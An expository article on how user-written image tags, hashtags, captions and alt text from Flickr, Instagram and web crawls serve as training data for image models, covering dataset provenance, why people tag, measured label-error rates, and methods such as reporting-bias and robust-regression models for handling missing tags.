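# User-written image tags and captions as training data: quality, bias and provenance

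## What user-written image annotation is and how it becomes training data

User-written image annotation is the text that people attach to pictures when they put them online. Someone uploading an album to the photo-sharing site Flickr may add titles and a few keywords, an Instagram user writes a caption with hashtags, and the owner of a small web shop fills in a description of each product photo. Few of them write with machine learning in mind, but developers train image models on enormous quantities of this text because it is already paired with pictures and they don't have to pay anyone to write it. How good the text is, and whether anyone agreed to this use of it, depends heavily on which kind of text a developer collected and how.

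A tag is a keyword that a user attaches to an image, and a hashtag is a tag written with # inside a post. A caption is free text that accompanies an image, such as a title, a description or the post itself. Alt text sits in the code of a web page and stands in for the image when a reader cannot see it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) notes that screen-reader software may read alt text aloud to a visually impaired person, and that a search engine may use it to index the page without analysing the picture. Large web crawls use alt text as a caption, although someone other than the photographer, or a program, may have written it.

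### Uploaders' words and hired workers' words

User-written annotation differs from labels in the older sense, which paid workers produce to order. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), a survey of the field, attributes the difference to payment and instructions, since people sharing their own images write captions for free and as they please, while crowd workers on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are paid and receive explicit guidance and examples of good text. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) makes the same distinction. It lists the SBU collection, a million Flickr photos with their owners' original captions, as user-written and the COCO collection as crowd-sourced.

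COCO (Common Objects in Context) uses Flickr users' photos but not the text they wrote. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, searched Flickr for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", so uploaders' keywords helped determine which photos they found but were not used after that. Lin and colleagues warned that Flickr captions might be inaccurate. They had workers remove unsuitable pictures, then had eight workers mark which of 91 kinds of object each remaining image showed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, hired further workers to write five new captions per image, and forty for a random 5,000 of the test images. Each caption had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without unimportant details, proper names or guesses about what happened before or after.

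Uploaders get no such list of rules. "Grandma's 80th in Lisbon" breaks most of them and is still a good caption for the family. So results about COCO's captions can't be assumed to hold for user-written captions, even though users took all the photos. Roughly 100,000 of the photos, about a third of COCO, also appear with their Flickr records in a collection called YFCC100M, so for those a direct comparison is possible in principle.

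Researchers call it weak supervision when they train a model on imperfect labels that take little work to collect and that nobody wrote for training. Marking the object categories in COCO's 328,000 images took about 20,000 worker hours, and the whole job, including outlining the objects, took over 70,000. In 2018, Facebook's researchers described a training set of 3.5 billion Instagram images. Marking the object categories in that many images at the same rate as in COCO would take more than 200 million hours.

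The other attraction of user-written tags is their large vocabulary. Lin and colleagues drew up their categories from existing lists, asked children aged four to eight to name every object they could see, and voted the resulting 272 candidates down to 91. Flickr users choose their own words. In *Real-time Analysis and Visualization of the YFCC100m Dataset*, Kalkowski, Schulze and colleagues counted about 7.9 million distinct user tags in YFCC100M. People designing an annotation project would not think of most of these words. But many of the most common tags name a date, a place or a camera, and describe little of what is in the picture.

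### A platform releases a collection

Developers have obtained such text in three main ways. The most open is for a platform to publish it, as Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, did in 2014 with the Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons 100 Million dataset (YFCC100M). The dataset contains about 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. Each item's record includes its title, description, tags, uploader, camera, time and, where available, location. About 68.6 million of the photos have tags from users, and about 3.3 million have machine tags, which a camera or an application added.

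The collection's makers chose roughly half of its items because they were videos or had geographic coordinates, and drew the rest at random from Flickr's Creative Commons photos. They took as many videos as they could because a random draw would have included very few, and as many photos with coordinates as they could to encourage research on place and time. They left out anything that users had marked as a screenshot or as "other". They then compared the result with 100 million random public Flickr items under any licence and found only small differences, at most 3.5 percentage points. The comparison they reported covers visual content, cameras, dates and countries, so it does not show how typical the users' words are.

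This text is often missing or uninformative. Kalkowski and colleagues found that 26 percent of titles follow the pattern of a camera-assigned file name, such as "DSC 12061999", and that only 31.7 percent of items have a description. Tags are more common than descriptions. At least one tag appears on 69 percent of items, and the tagged items have about seven each. Of about 578,000 users, 1.7 percent supplied half of all the items, so a model trained on the whole collection learns disproportionately from the habits of fewer than 10,000 people.

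How much of YFCC100M is usable depends on the kind of text a developer wants. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) kept only photos with titles or descriptions in natural English, which left 15 million.

### A platform trains on its own users' posts

A company that runs a platform can train models on its users' posts without publishing a dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at Facebook, the owner of Instagram, trained models on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images with no manual labelling. They first chose a set of hashtags. One version had about 1,500 hashtags that match the categories of ImageNet, a large crowd-labelled collection used as a standard test for image classifiers. The largest version had about 17,000 nouns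 from the lexical database WordNet. The researchers then downloaded images that carried at least one of the chosen hashtags and discarded every hashtag outside the set. They also used WordNet to merge hashtags with the same meaning, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label.

The remaining hashtags serve as the correct labels. For each image, the model produces a probability for every hashtag in the vocabulary, and training moves those probabilities toward the hashtags that the user wrote. If a photo has k hashtags, each gets 1/k of the target probability. In one of the billion-image sets, photos had about two hashtags on average. This is pretraining, a general first round of training before a developer adapts the model to a particular task. A model pretrained this way set a record on ImageNet at the time.

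Outsiders can browse Instagram by hashtag to get an impression of the material, but they cannot find out which images Facebook used or download them in bulk. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that this prevented other groups from replicating the work.

### How CLIP and image generators use the pairs

A model trained to predict hashtags can name only the hashtags on its list, and it learns nothing from the rest of the post. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI criticized earlier weakly supervised work for this, arguing that a fixed list of classes limits what a model can learn, whereas ordinary language can express almost anything visible. They developed CLIP, a family of models trained to match each image with its own caption among many others. Because YFCC100M had shrunk so much, they gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for text containing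 any of 500,000 words and phrases, drawn mostly from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

Training runs in batches of N pairs. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The similarity s(i, j) between picture i and caption j is the cosine of the angle between their two lists. For picture i the training error is

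−log [ exp(c·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(c·s(i, j)) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch and c is a scale factor that the training also adjusts. The error is small when the picture lies much closer to its own caption than to anyone else's. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures, and the two errors are averaged. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each step involves about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are right.

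CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people put next to images varies so much. Predicting which words occur, regardless of order, was three times as efficient, and matching captions to images was four times as efficient again. This matters particularly for user-written text, because nobody could guess the exact wording of "finally made it!!" from a photo of a summit. To match the two, a model only has to score that caption higher than the others in the batch, and a loose hint may be enough. Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. A developer types in the category names, and the model picks the one closest to the image.

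Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion train on the same kind of image-text pair. During training, software adds random noise to an image, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption. Over many pairs, the model learns to associate words with visual patterns. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. How the model depicts a word therefore depends largely on which images people happened to write that word next to.

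### A crawler collects image links and alt text

OpenAI released CLIP but not its 400 million training pairs. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, set out to build an open substitute from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages updated about monthly. Schuhmann and colleagues describe how LAION built its largest collection, LAION-5B. Software searches the code of each archived page for image elements and keeps those with alt text. It detects the language, downloads the image, and drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. An existing CLIP model then scores how well each picture matches its text, and the software discards English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26. This step removed around 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

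CommonPool is larger and less filtered than LAION-5B. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) extracted about 88 billion links to images with non-empty alt text from all Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. After removing material that their classifiers marked as unsafe and images too similar to those in standard test sets, they drew a random 12.8 billion and blurred the faces. They did not filter for how well the text matched the image, so that other researchers could test their own filters. A CLIP model trained on their best selection, the 1.4 billion pairs of DataComp-1B, scored 79.2 percent on ImageNet, against 75.5 percent for OpenAI's model of the same design and training compute. Both CommonPool and LAION-5B consist of links and text, not the images themselves, which makes it harder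 to establish later where a picture came from.

Images found through their text differ from images vetted by hired workers. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by searching only LAION's captions. Images within a category were far less alike in the rebuilt version than in the original, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on it.

### Who writes alt text

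Not every finding about LAION applies to people who post photos, because its image descriptions come from different kinds of sources. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, looks at the websites that supply the most pairs to LAION-5B. Nearly 155 million come from Pinterest, where users learned to write alt text because the site displays it as the caption. This is user annotation in the full sense. Another 140 million come from Shopify, whose shop owners often write for search engines, so their text is closer to advertising. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplies 72 million, and there software, rather than a human annotator, apparently fills in the alt text from the words on the slides. Together, the three sites supply only about 6 percent of the collection.

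The proportions also vary by subset. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI* reports that Andy Baio and Simon Willison examined 12 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion. Pinterest supplied 8.5 percent of them, about three times its share of LAION-5B. The sample leaned toward attractive pictures.

For much of the remainder, the web address does not show who the image belongs to. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) classified the fifty domains that supply the most images to an English-language portion of CommonPool. Of the images from those domains, 27.1 percent are on content delivery networks, which store files for other sites, and 18.6 percent are on website-hosting services. A picture at such an address could belong to a hobby photographer or a furniture retailer.

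The crawls also miss images that have no alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites extensive research showing that a large proportion of websites do not follow the accessibility guidelines for alt text, and according to Buschek and Thorp, under 40 percent of web images have any. Alt text is rarer still on social platforms. According to Digital Seams' *Image descriptions on Bluesky*, 80 percent of image posts on Bluesky have no description, and on Twitter in 2019 the figure was 99.9 percent. A crawler that reads only alt text misses most of what these users write, because they write it in the post. Evidence from YFCC100M, SBU or Instagram therefore applies directly to user annotation, while evidence from LAION and CommonPool applies to a mixture in which users' own words make up a substantial but unknown share.

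Newer crawls will be even more mixed, as site owners use AI to write alt text. Dries Buytaert built an automated system to write the missing alt text for about 9,000 images on his website. Drupal, a widely used publishing system, has an add-on that does similar work. It had 12,465 installations in the week of November 15, 2026, according to Drupal's *AI Image Alt Text project page*.

### Which models are known to use it

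The documented cases are mostly open models. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that most community replications and extensions of CLIP rely on open web collections, most commonly LAION's. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents a subset of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion pairs. The subset keeps users' images but replaces their captions with new, structured ones for training image generators. Lee and colleagues note that CommonPool had passed two million downloads by July 2025, though a download doesn't show that a model was trained on the data.

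Early versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained in part on LAION-5B, and Google's Imagen trained in part on LAION-400M, a smaller, earlier collection. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended LAION-5B for academic research only. OpenAI described how it collected the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check how much of the text came from users. It is reasonable to infer from how developers built these earlier models that their leading commercial models of 2026 also learned from user-written text, but the public record on the older systems cannot confirm it.

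## Why people tag and caption photos, and the errors that result

A tag can serve its writer well and still be a poor label, because most people tag a photo to find it again or to get others to look at it. *Why we tag* (Ames and Naaman, 2007) studied these motives on Flickr and in ZoneTag, a cameraphone tool that uploaded pictures to Flickr. It classified them by audience and function, based on in-depth interviews with 13 Flickr users. The audience is either the user or other people, and the function is either organisation, which makes photos easier to find, or communication, which adds context. So someone might tag a photo "Lisbon 2006" to find it later, "Aunt Rosa" to remember who was there, "jazzfest" so that it turns up beside other visitors' festival photos, or "my new lens" to give fellow photographers context.

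Most of the 13 interviewees had one or two main motives. Angus and Thelwall (2010), in *Motivations for image publishing and tagging on Flickr*, report that the leading motive in these interviews was organising photos for other people, with the user's own retrieval and communication with others tied for second. In their own questionnaire, which 33 people answered, communication with others came out slightly ahead. Both samples are too small to establish the order, but neither suggests that people tag mainly to keep a private archive tidy.

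A larger survey, *Why Do People Tag?*, drew 251 valid replies from 1,467 Flickr users who tagged in English. Respondents ranked the general public as their most important audience, followed by themselves and then, slightly lower, family and friends. Those who cared more about the public or about finding their own photos had used more distinct tags, while caring about family and friends made no significant difference. One possible explanation in the survey is that people describe photos to their relatives through titles, captions and email instead. If so, a photo's tags and caption may address different readers, and a developer who keeps only one of them sees only part of what users considered worth writing.

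Instagram users also added hashtags to gain followers. *Analyzing User Activities, Demographics, Social Network Structure and User-Generated Content on Instagram* (2014) notes that users combined popular hashtags for this purpose, and lists #love, #follow, #instagood, #me and #like as the five most frequent in its sample. In the sample behind *Language in Our Time* (2019), the share of posts with hashtags rose from under 2 percent when Instagram launched in 2010 to almost 70 percent by the end of 2015. *Tagvisor* (2018) gives a somewhat lower figure, about 60 percent, for posts from New York, Los Angeles and London in the second half of 2015.

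### How motives turn into label errors

Hashtags that people add for attention are often useless as labels. *HARRISON* (2016), a benchmark for hashtag recommendation, gives #like4like and #followforfollow as examples of meaningless hashtags. They fit any photo equally well, so they can't teach a model anything about images. In *Content Description on a Mobile Image Sharing Service* (2018), Dorsch coded 14,649 hashtags by hand, on 1,000 Instagram pictures from ten categories such as pets, food and selfies, and classed 60.2 percent as related to content. The others included emotions, whole sentences, appeals such as #followme and references to Instagram itself.

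The 60.2 percent figure is generous because Dorsch counted abstract and symbolic meanings as content and collected the pictures through hashtags that named the categories, so each picture started with at least one hashtag that fitted. Dorsch dropped a planned category for gadgets after a trial run because too many pictures under #gadget had nothing to do with gadgets or broke the coding rules.

Developers often treat many hashtags as a sign of spam. *HARRISON* excluded images with more than ten as probably commercial, although the posts in Dorsch's sample averaged about 15. In *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags*, Izadinia, Farhadi and colleagues (2014) suspected that heavily tagged Flickr photos had less reliable tags, but found no significant effect. The order of the tags mattered more. A tag in first or second place had about a 65 percent chance of being accurate,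 compared with about 35 percent for one in twentieth place or later.

Tagging a whole batch of photos at once can also produce false labels. Marshall (2009), in *No Bull, No Spin*, collected 603 Flickr photos, by 427 people, of a mosaic of a bull in the floor of a Milan shopping arcade. Among the 105 photographers who posted a series, 44 percent gave every photo the same tags, but only 11 percent repeated the same caption. Copying tags does little harm when the photos are nearly identical, but in an ordinary holiday album, photos of the airport and the hotel breakfast can end up tagged "beach". Marshall found tags that referred to other stops on the photographer's trip.

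Place-name tags are usually true, but they can be hard for a model to learn from. Of the mosaic photos with English text and at least one tag, 85 percent were tagged "Milan" and 66 percent "Italy", but only 25 percent were tagged "bull", although every photo shows the bull. The word "bull" appears in 42 percent of the titles and 65 percent of the captions. A city's name helps people search for holiday photos, but a picture of a patch of floor contains little that a model can connect with that name. Izadinia and colleagues doubt that a model can learn YFCC100M's many year and camera tags from images alone. *Sampled Image Tagging and Retrieval Methods on User Generated Content* (Ni, Zaragoza and colleagues, 2016) lists misspellings and overly specific tags among the collection's other kinds of noise.

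Private references make sense only to people who know the photographer. One of Marshall's photos has the tags "Arriving Home", "Dinner With Lia" and "Milan or Bust", which probably work very well for the photographer. Personal names appeared 100 times in tags, compared with 45 times in titles and 42 in captions. In titles and captions, the names nearly always accompanied a picture of a person. But 14 photos that showed only the floor mosaic had names among their tags, so a model trained on them would associate those names with the mosaic.

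Even people who mean to describe the picture choose different words. Izadinia and colleagues note that "cat" and "gato" are tags for the same animal, while "rock" can mean a kind of music or a kind of landscape. Flickr users also split "New York" into "New" and "York", and "New" means very little alone. When synonyms count as separate labels, a photo tagged only "gato" is treated as an example of something that is not a cat. Merging hashtags with the same meaning, as Facebook's researchers did for their Instagram models, helps with synonyms but not with ambiguous tags like "rock".

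### An example with dogs

The remaining error is the missing label, where the user does not mention something visible. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos show a dog. Users tag 30 of these "dog", but also tag 10 photos that show no dog, perhaps a picture of a hot dog or the rest of an album from the park.

| | Tagged "dog" | Not tagged "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
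| Shows a dog | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Shows no dog | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of tagged photos that really show a dog, here 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of dog photos that have the tag, here 30 out of 100, or 30 percent. If a developer assumes that untagged photos don't show a dog, the 70 untagged dog photos become negative examples. The model is then trained against the label "dog" on 70 dog photos and toward it on only 30, although models can tolerate a good deal of such noise.

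Overall accuracy is misleading here. The tags are correct for 920 of the 1,000 photos, but someone who never used the word "dog" would be correct for 900. Tags are also a poor basis for testing. A perfect dog detector would pick out the 100 dog photos, but its precision would appear to be 30 percent when scored against the tags, because only 30 of those photos have the tag.

### Measured rates

Real tags have shown a similar pattern. Izadinia and colleagues used NUS-WIDE, a set of 269,642 Flickr images that university and high-school students had labelled for 81 concepts, and compared the students' labels with the uploaders' tags. Uploaders had tagged a concept in 38 percent of the cases where it applied (the recall), and 62 percent of their tags for these concepts were correct. Recall ranged from 94 percent for "cat" to 2 percent for "person", because people rarely describe a friend as a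 "person".

Users rarely add any particular wrong tag, so a precision of 62 percent doesn't necessarily mean that they tag carelessly. When a concept doesn't apply to a photo, the chance that a user adds its tag is only about 1 percent. But most of the 81 concepts don't apply to a given photo, so there are many opportunities for error. The average image had 1.3 of the 81 tags, or about 0.8 correct tags and 0.5 wrong ones.

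These rates are approximate, as Izadinia and colleagues warn. NUS-WIDE contains images found by keyword search, so it is not a random sample of Flickr, and the students did not check every image for every concept. Some apparent errors are disagreements about what a word means. Many of the photos tagged "cat" that the students had not labelled as cats showed tigers, lions or people in cat costumes.

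Marshall's collection avoids most of these difficulties for one concept, since it includes only photos that show the bull mosaic. Of the photos with English text, 83 percent lacked the tag "bull", counting those with no tags. The true rate of omission is probably higher, because Marshall found most of the photos through text searches, which miss photos with little or no text.

The evidence for Instagram is weaker. In *Towards Bottom-Up Analysis of Social Food*, Rich, Haddadi and Hospedales (2016) downloaded 808,964 images with food-related hashtags and ran an ImageNet-trained classifier on them. It confidently classified about 19 percent as food or a food container and 11 percent as something else. The rest were uncertain, so the true share of food pictures could be anywhere between 19 and 89 percent. The 11 percent, largely website screenshots and menus, is more useful as a rough minimum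 for irrelevant tags. The paper also gives examples of irrelevant and missing tags. Some people put #dinner on a picture of the friends they ate with, and a cake tagged #foodporn but not #cake becomes a negative example for cakes.

Giannoulakis and Tsapatsoulis (2016), in *Evaluating the descriptive power of Instagram hashtags*, took 1,000 Instagram images and chose the one to four of each owner's hashtags that they considered most descriptive. They then asked other people to choose suitable hashtags for the images, and 66 percent of the choices agreed with the owner's. This suggests that other people often find an owner's most descriptive hashtags suitable, but the study doesn't measure how many of the remaining hashtags are irrelevant, because the researchers had excluded them.

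### Separating what is visible from what people mention

The 70 untagged dog photos would do less damage if training accounted for missing tags. Izadinia and colleagues did this by giving each tag a single probability that a user supplies it when it applies, which in the invented example would be 0.3 for every dog photo. But people don't leave tags out at random. They are more likely to mention a dog that fills the frame than one asleep behind a birthday cake.

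Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, therefore let the chance of a mention depend on the image. Reporting bias is the systematic gap between what is true of a scene and what people choose to say about it, and some of its patterns, such as not calling a banana yellow, are common to nearly everyone. For a given word and an image I, let z be 1 if the thing is visible and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the person mentions it and 0 if not. The model is

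h(y | I) = Σⱼ r(y | z = j, I) · v(z = j | I), with j = 0 or 1

Here v is the probability that the thing is visible. The relevance term r is the probability that a person mentions it, given the image and whether the thing is visible. Adding up the two cases, visible and not visible, gives h, the probability that the word appears in the person's text.

For the photo of the dog behind the cake, a model might give these probabilities, which are again invented: 0.95 that a dog is visible, 0.2 that the user mentions a dog if it is visible, and 0.01 that the user mentions one if it is not. The probability of the tag "dog" is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.19. If the user did not write "dog", this prediction fits the data well, even though the model gives a high probability that a dog is visible. An ordinary classifier uses a single probability for both whether a dog is visible and whether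 the user mentions it, so the missing tag pushes it toward "no dog".

The training data record whether people mentioned a thing (y) but never whether it was visible (z). A low rate of mentions could therefore mean that dogs are rare or that people don't bother to write about them, and the formula alone is not enough to tell which. Misra and colleagues began training with the assumption that people mention a thing exactly when it is visible, then let the model adjust the relevance term from halfway through. This probably helps keep v, the estimate of what is visible, tied to visible content.

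They tested the method on COCO, training on the crowd workers' captions and checking the results against the separate object labels. They scored each model by mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the images that have a label above those that don't, up to a perfect 100. Across 73 kinds of object, their visibility classifier scored 66.8, compared with 63.7 for an existing method that treated unmentioned objects as absent. A model trained on the true object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. COCO's workers were told to describe everything important, but they still mentioned the most neglected kind of object only about half as often as it appeared.

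Another comparison supports the idea that what people leave out depends on the picture. The task was to predict which of 1,000 common words appear in COCO's captions. The existing method scored 34.0 and the full new model scored 36.3, but a version of the new model whose relevance term ignored the image scored only 34.3.

The gain was larger on users' own tags. Misra and colleagues took about 89,000 photos from YFCC100M, each with 5 to 30 tags found in WordNet, and trained models to predict the 1,000 most common tags. Their method raised the score from 5.7 to 11.2, while adding the same number of parameters to the older method lowered it to 4.5. But these photos had no independent labels, so the test used the users' tags as the correct answers and shows only that the model got better at predicting what people write. The evidence that it also got better at recognising what is in a photo comes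 from COCO, where the improvement was much smaller.

### Taking the user into account

In Misra and colleagues' model, two people who upload the same picture are equally likely to write any given word. Marshall's photographers took nearly identical pictures but tagged them very differently, which suggests that the model leaves out a lot by ignoring who writes the tags. *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision* (Veit, Nickel and colleagues, 2017) treats hashtags as self-expression and includes the person who wrote them in the model.

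They worked with 55.6 million photos by 315,745 users in YFCC100M. They removed numerical tags and the ten most frequent tags, which included #canon and #instagram, and kept the next 100,000. They also dropped users who averaged more than 15 tags per image, as spammers. The model represents each image, each hashtag and each user as a list of numbers, which it learns from the data. It scores a combination of the three as

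s = Σ w(a, b, c) · h(a) · f(b) · u(c)

where h, f and u are the lists for the hashtag, the image and the user, and the sum runs over every combination of one entry from each. The weights w are the same for everybody. Once the user is fixed, the formula reduces to a personal rule for matching images to hashtags, so the same photo of a cliff or a guitarist can have a different relation to #rock depending on who posted it.

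For training, Veit and colleagues took real combinations of image, hashtag and user, and replaced one of the three. The model had to score the real combination higher than the altered one. This method makes a weaker assumption about missing tags than the dog example, because a tag the user did not write only has to rank below one they did.

The test was to predict hashtags for photos that each user uploaded after the training photos. A prediction counted as right if the user had written that hashtag.

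| Method | First guess right | At least one of ten guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent hashtags overall | 1.68% | 9.65% |
| Best model using only the image | 29.24% | 56.47% |
| The user's own most frequent hashtags, ignoring the image | 38.07% | 62.55% |
| Best model using image and user | 43.65% | 72.12% |

Adding information about the user raised the accuracy of the model's first guess by about 14 percentage points. But predicting the user's favourite hashtags without using the photo was already almost 9 points more accurate than the best image-only model, and adding the image gained less than 6 more. Batch tagging probably explains part of this, since someone who has tagged 200 photos "wedding2009" may well tag the next one the same way.

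The model also used the user's history to resolve some ambiguities. It changed #nature to #central park for a user who often wrote about New York, and switched from English to Spanish for another. Users with more than about 27 photos benefited most. The model has no history for new users.

As in Misra and colleagues' Flickr experiment, the test treated whatever users had written as correct, so the gain does not show that the model recognised more of what was in the pictures. The method also requires knowing who posted each photo, which a web crawl of image links and alt text usually does not record.

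## How image models learn from noisy hashtags

Misra, Veit and their colleagues tried to model why a person does or doesn't write a given word. In 2018, Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook instead trained models on Instagram hashtags as if they were correct, relying on the number of images to make up for the errors. The models were very good at naming what is in a picture, and they lost little accuracy when the researchers deliberately added wrong hashtags. But the added errors were random, unlike many of the errors that users make.

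### The training objective

The model's probabilities for the hashtags come from a function called a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. Since each of an image's k hashtags has a target of 1/k, the training error for image I is

−(1/k) · Σ log p(h | I)

where the sum runs over those k hashtags and p(h | I) is the probability that the model gives to hashtag h. For a photo with #dog and #park, the error is smallest when each gets a probability of one half. Every other hashtag should then get zero, including correct ones that the user left out.

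Mahajan and colleagues also tried training the model to predict separately whether each hashtag applied to a photo. The results were significantly worse, even though this method looks better suited to photos with several hashtags. They thought they might first need to fill in missing labels.

People post similar pictures with different hashtags, so the model can't predict the hashtags on every photo correctly. On average, it does best by predicting the mix of hashtags that users put on similar pictures. The model therefore learns how people tag, and it learns what pictures contain only as far as the tags reflect it.

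To test what a model had learned, the researchers removed its hashtag layer and adapted the rest to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They either trained the whole network further, which is called fine-tuning, or left it fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Their largest model had trained on 940 million images with the 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's categories. After fine-tuning, it reached 85.4 percent accuracy, the record at the time, while similar networks trained on ImageNet alone levelled off at about 79.6 percent. A smaller network trained on all 3.5 billion images reached 83.6 percent with only a linear classifier, so it had already learned most of what it needed before it saw ImageNet's labels.

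Some hashtags are much easier to learn than others. #eiffeltower nearly always refers to the same sight, whereas #party can go with almost any picture of people. Across 5,730 hashtags, Mahajan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between published ratings of a noun's concreteness and how well their model predicted the hashtag.

### Adding random errors

It is hard to measure how many Instagram hashtags are wrong or missing, so Mahajan and colleagues added errors and measured the effect. Using one billion images with 17,000 different hashtags, they replaced a fixed share of the hashtags, chosen at random, with others from the vocabulary, drawn in proportion to how common they were. They then trained a network on the altered labels and tested it on ImageNet with a linear classifier, because fine-tuning the whole network might have hidden the effect of the errors.

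Replacing 10 percent of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and replacing 25 percent lowered it by about 2 points. These replacements added to the errors users had already made, so the experiment shows that extra random noise does little harm, but not how much better the model would have been with perfect hashtags.

A short formula helps to explain the small loss. Let q(h | I) be the share of hashtag h among the hashtags that users put on pictures like I, and let m(h) be its share in the whole collection. After random replacement of a fraction p of all hashtags, the share becomes approximately

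q′(h | I) = (1 − p) · q(h | I) + p · m(h)

The last term is the same for every image. Suppose #dog makes up 40 percent of the hashtags on pictures of dogs, 2 percent on pictures of cats and 1 percent overall. With a quarter of the hashtags replaced, its share falls to 30.25 percent on pictures of dogs and 1.75 percent on pictures of cats. The gap shrinks by a quarter, but the share on pictures of dogs is still much higher. This kind of noise can't change which of two images has the higher share of a given hashtag, but it can change which of two hashtags is more common on one image if a hashtag that is rare overall was only slightly ahead of a common one.

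Noise also leaves the networks less to learn from, but this hardly mattered here because the dataset was so large. The billion images had about two hashtags each, so about 1.5 billion original hashtags remained after a quarter were gone. In other experiments, accuracy rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the researchers multiplied the number of images by a given factor, so losing a modest fraction of a huge collection lowers accuracy only slightly. Mahajan and colleagues also attribute the robustness to underfitting, because their networks were too small to fit billions of images closely and so had little capacity to memorise individual wrong hashtags.

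### Errors that follow a pattern

Researchers had used random label changes to imitate noisy data before, and Boakye, Farfade and colleagues (2016), in *Tag Prediction at Flickr*, considered this unrealistic. In their own work on Flickr, the most common problem was missing labels. People leave out labels for reasons that often have to do with the picture, as in this invented example:

| Photo | Shows a dog | Users who tag it "dog" |
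|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park | Yes | 60% |
| Empty park | No | 6% |
| Dog on a sofa | Yes | 5% |

Some people who photograph their dog in a park may tag the whole album "dog", including pictures of the empty park, but caption pictures taken at home with the dog's name or "lazy Sunday". A perfect tag predictor would learn exactly how often each kind of picture is tagged "dog". If empty parks get the tag more often than dogs on sofas, the predictor would rank the empty park higher in a search for pictures of dogs.

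More data would not help, since it would only make the estimates of 6 and 5 percent more precise. The noise experiment would not reveal the problem either. If #dog makes up 1 percent of all tags and each photo has one tag, replacing a quarter of the tags at random changes 6 and 5 percent to 4.75 and 4 percent, which leaves their order the same.

The damage depends on how developers use the model. Even if users tag only 5 percent of photos of a dog on a sofa "dog", the model can learn to distinguish them from photos of an empty sofa, as long as users almost never tag those "dog". A classifier trained afterwards on correct labels can use that distinction, which may be why hashtag models did so well on ImageNet. A model that applies users' tags directly doesn't get this correction.

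### Allowing for omitted tags

Robust logistic regression, which Izadinia and colleagues used on Flickr tags in 2014, tries to make the correction during training. For each tag, the method learns a set of weights w and applies them to a list of numbers x that describes the image. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the tag applies. A further number, π, is the probability that a user supplies the tag when it does apply. The chance of seeing the tag is then

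P(tag | x) = π · σ(w·x)

This changes the training error for a photo that lacks the tag. In ordinary logistic regression, the error is −ln(1 − σ), which grows without limit as the classifier becomes more certain that the tag applies. In the robust version, it is −ln(1 − πσ), which can't exceed −ln(1 − π). If users supply the tag half the time, the maximum error is about 0.69, which limits how much any one untagged photo can change the classifier.

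During training, the method estimates how likely it is that the tag applies to an untagged photo anyway:

(1 − π)σ / (1 − πσ)

Suppose that users tag 30 percent of dog photos "dog" and the classifier gives an untagged photo a 90 percent chance of showing one. The formula gives 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86. Ordinary regression would lower the classifier's score in proportion to 0.9, the gap between its prediction and "no dog". The robust version lowers it in proportion to only 0.04, the gap between 0.90 and 0.86. It then updates π from the new estimates and repeats.

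Izadinia and colleagues trained on about 4.8 million Flickr photos and tested the results against the students' labels in NUS-WIDE. The F-score in the table combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Training labels and method | F-score |
|---|---|
| Flickr tags, ordinary regression | 31.6 |
| Flickr tags, robust regression | 32.3 |
| Students' labels, ordinary regression | 36.0 |
| Flickr tags, ordinary regression, then calibration | 36.6 |
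| Flickr tags, robust regression, then calibration | 36.7 |

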